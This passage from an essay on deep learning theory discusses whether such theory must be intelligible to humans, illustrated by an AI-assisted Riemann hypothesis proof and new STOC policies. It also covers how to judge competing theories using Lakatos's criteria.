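Despite a partial retraction, Chan still considers it far from established that any theory will explain why overparameterized networks generalize, why particular architectures work or which features a network learns. Chan also sees nothing in this tradition that addresses the puzzles raised by random labels or by Nagarajan and Kolter.

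One reader replied that μP might help with training but didn't see how it could lead to an understanding relevant to safety, since it only keeps the size of a network's internal signals stable. Chan agreed that safety was probably not its main use. Chan had mentioned μP because some people dismiss theory for having no successes, and conceded that the lack of other successes supports their view. Another reader recommended Roberts and Yaida's approach but guessed that mean-field theory describes networks better. In the dispute over the terms that singular learning theory treats as minor, a critic asked a defender to join in recording their opposing guesses.

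### Does a person have to understand the theory?

Some people think building a theory is pointless because AI will understand itself first. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that people who oversee AI will need a theory they can follow. Chan finds this their weakest reply to critics, largely because of doubts about how useful current work is.

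A later event in mathematics bears on this reply. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof takes up 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge did not publish a version for human readers, which would be about 60,000 pages long according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

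So a person working with AI made the breakthrough, as Simon and colleagues would expect, but it did not bring understanding. Theoretical computer scientists have a similar problem. The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in the field, warns in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up to about twice the usual number, and *STOC 2027 Submissions* lists 1,665. Authors must now explain each paper in a 20-to-30-minute video, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, according to the *Author Video Instructions*.

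Deep learning theory may be harder to hand over to AI than mathematics, because nobody has stated its main questions as precisely as the Riemann hypothesis. A computer can check whether an argument proves a theorem, but not whether the theorem explains why networks generalize.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to be intelligible to people and give them insight. Whether a theory of deep learning has to do the same depends on the standard used to judge it.

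A guarantee such as an upper limit on error doesn't need a proof that people can follow, as long as a computer has checked the proof. But someone has to understand the theorem's statement well enough to judge whether its assumptions fit the network and the data. For instance, a limit proved for independent examples gives no guarantee for a text whose tokens depend on one another.

A simulator that nobody understood could also meet the standard of advance prediction if its forecasts kept coming true. But its users, like users of scaling laws today, would have only that record to rely on and could not tell whether a new training method would make it fail.

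It is less clear what would count as a mechanistic account. A full list of the weights specifies exactly what a network computes, but nobody would call it an explanation. A mechanistic account has to organize this information so that a person or program can use it. ARC would accept an explanation that only an algorithm can use, but such an explanation would not help a researcher rebuild the mechanism by hand, as others did with curve detectors.

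In an effective theory, people have to understand the large-scale quantities, the relation between them and the range in which that relation holds, but not the derivation. Early users of Boyle's law, for example, didn't understand its derivation. Simon and colleagues ask for more, because they want a theory to be intuitive, and one with an unreadable derivation could hardly be intuitive.

### Which theories compete

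Simon and colleagues consider the main approaches to deep learning theory essentially complementary, because each either seeks a mechanics of learning or would benefit from one. This is plausible for whole approaches, but particular theories do compete when they give different answers to the same question about the same network.

| Theories | Questions they answer | Do they compete? |
|---|---|---|
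| Cagnetta and colleagues' theory; Liu and Gore's | What sets the exponent for data in a scaling law? | Yes |
| The Clock; the Pizza | How does a network add? | Only as accounts of the same network |
| A compression bound; a scaling law | How high could the loss be? How high will it be? | No, unless the forecast exceeds the limit |
| The central flow; circuit tracing | What path do the weights take? How does the trained network process a prompt? | No |

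For theories that compete, Lakatos's test suggests a procedure:

1. Agree on the quantity, the type of network and the data in dispute.
2. Find a condition under which the theories predict different results. For the exponents, this could mean a change of training text.
3. Record both predictions, and the result that would count against each, before running the experiment.
4. If a prediction fails, check the assumptions behind the measurement as well as the theory.
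5. Prefer the theory that ruled out more and turned out to be right.

The fourth step is there because every measurement itself depends on theories. Lakatos discusses Prout's hypothesis that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured 35.5 for chlorine, which seemed to refute Prout because they assumed that their purified chlorine contained only one kind of atom. It was a mixture of two. Similarly, a measured scaling exponent depends on the assumed loss floor, so that is the assumption to check.

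Scientists need not abandon a theory that fails such a test. Lakatos thought they should keep even a refuted theory until they have a better one, since every theory faces some contrary evidence from the start.

Researchers need not choose between theories that answer different questions. They can judge each theory by its own standard and then check that the answers fit together, as Kuhn's criterion of consistency requires. Such a check against the random-label experiment revealed the flaw in Than and Phan's error bound. Researchers can also try to derive one theory's findings from another, as theorists did when they derived the waves in modular-addition networks from how training works.

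Theories that don't contradict each other may still compete for researchers' time, which is much of what Chan disagrees with Simon and colleagues about. Lakatos's test is a less reliable guide to how that time should be spent. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach, with his encouragement, described the research programme that attributed group differences in intelligence test scores to environment as degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn showed that scores had risen too much between generations for heredity to be the reason, and the environmental programme took the lead. Lakatos held that philosophers should appraise programmes without telling scientists which to pursue. But funders have to choose, and Urbach's mistake is a reason to keep some money in programmes that have yet to predict anything new.
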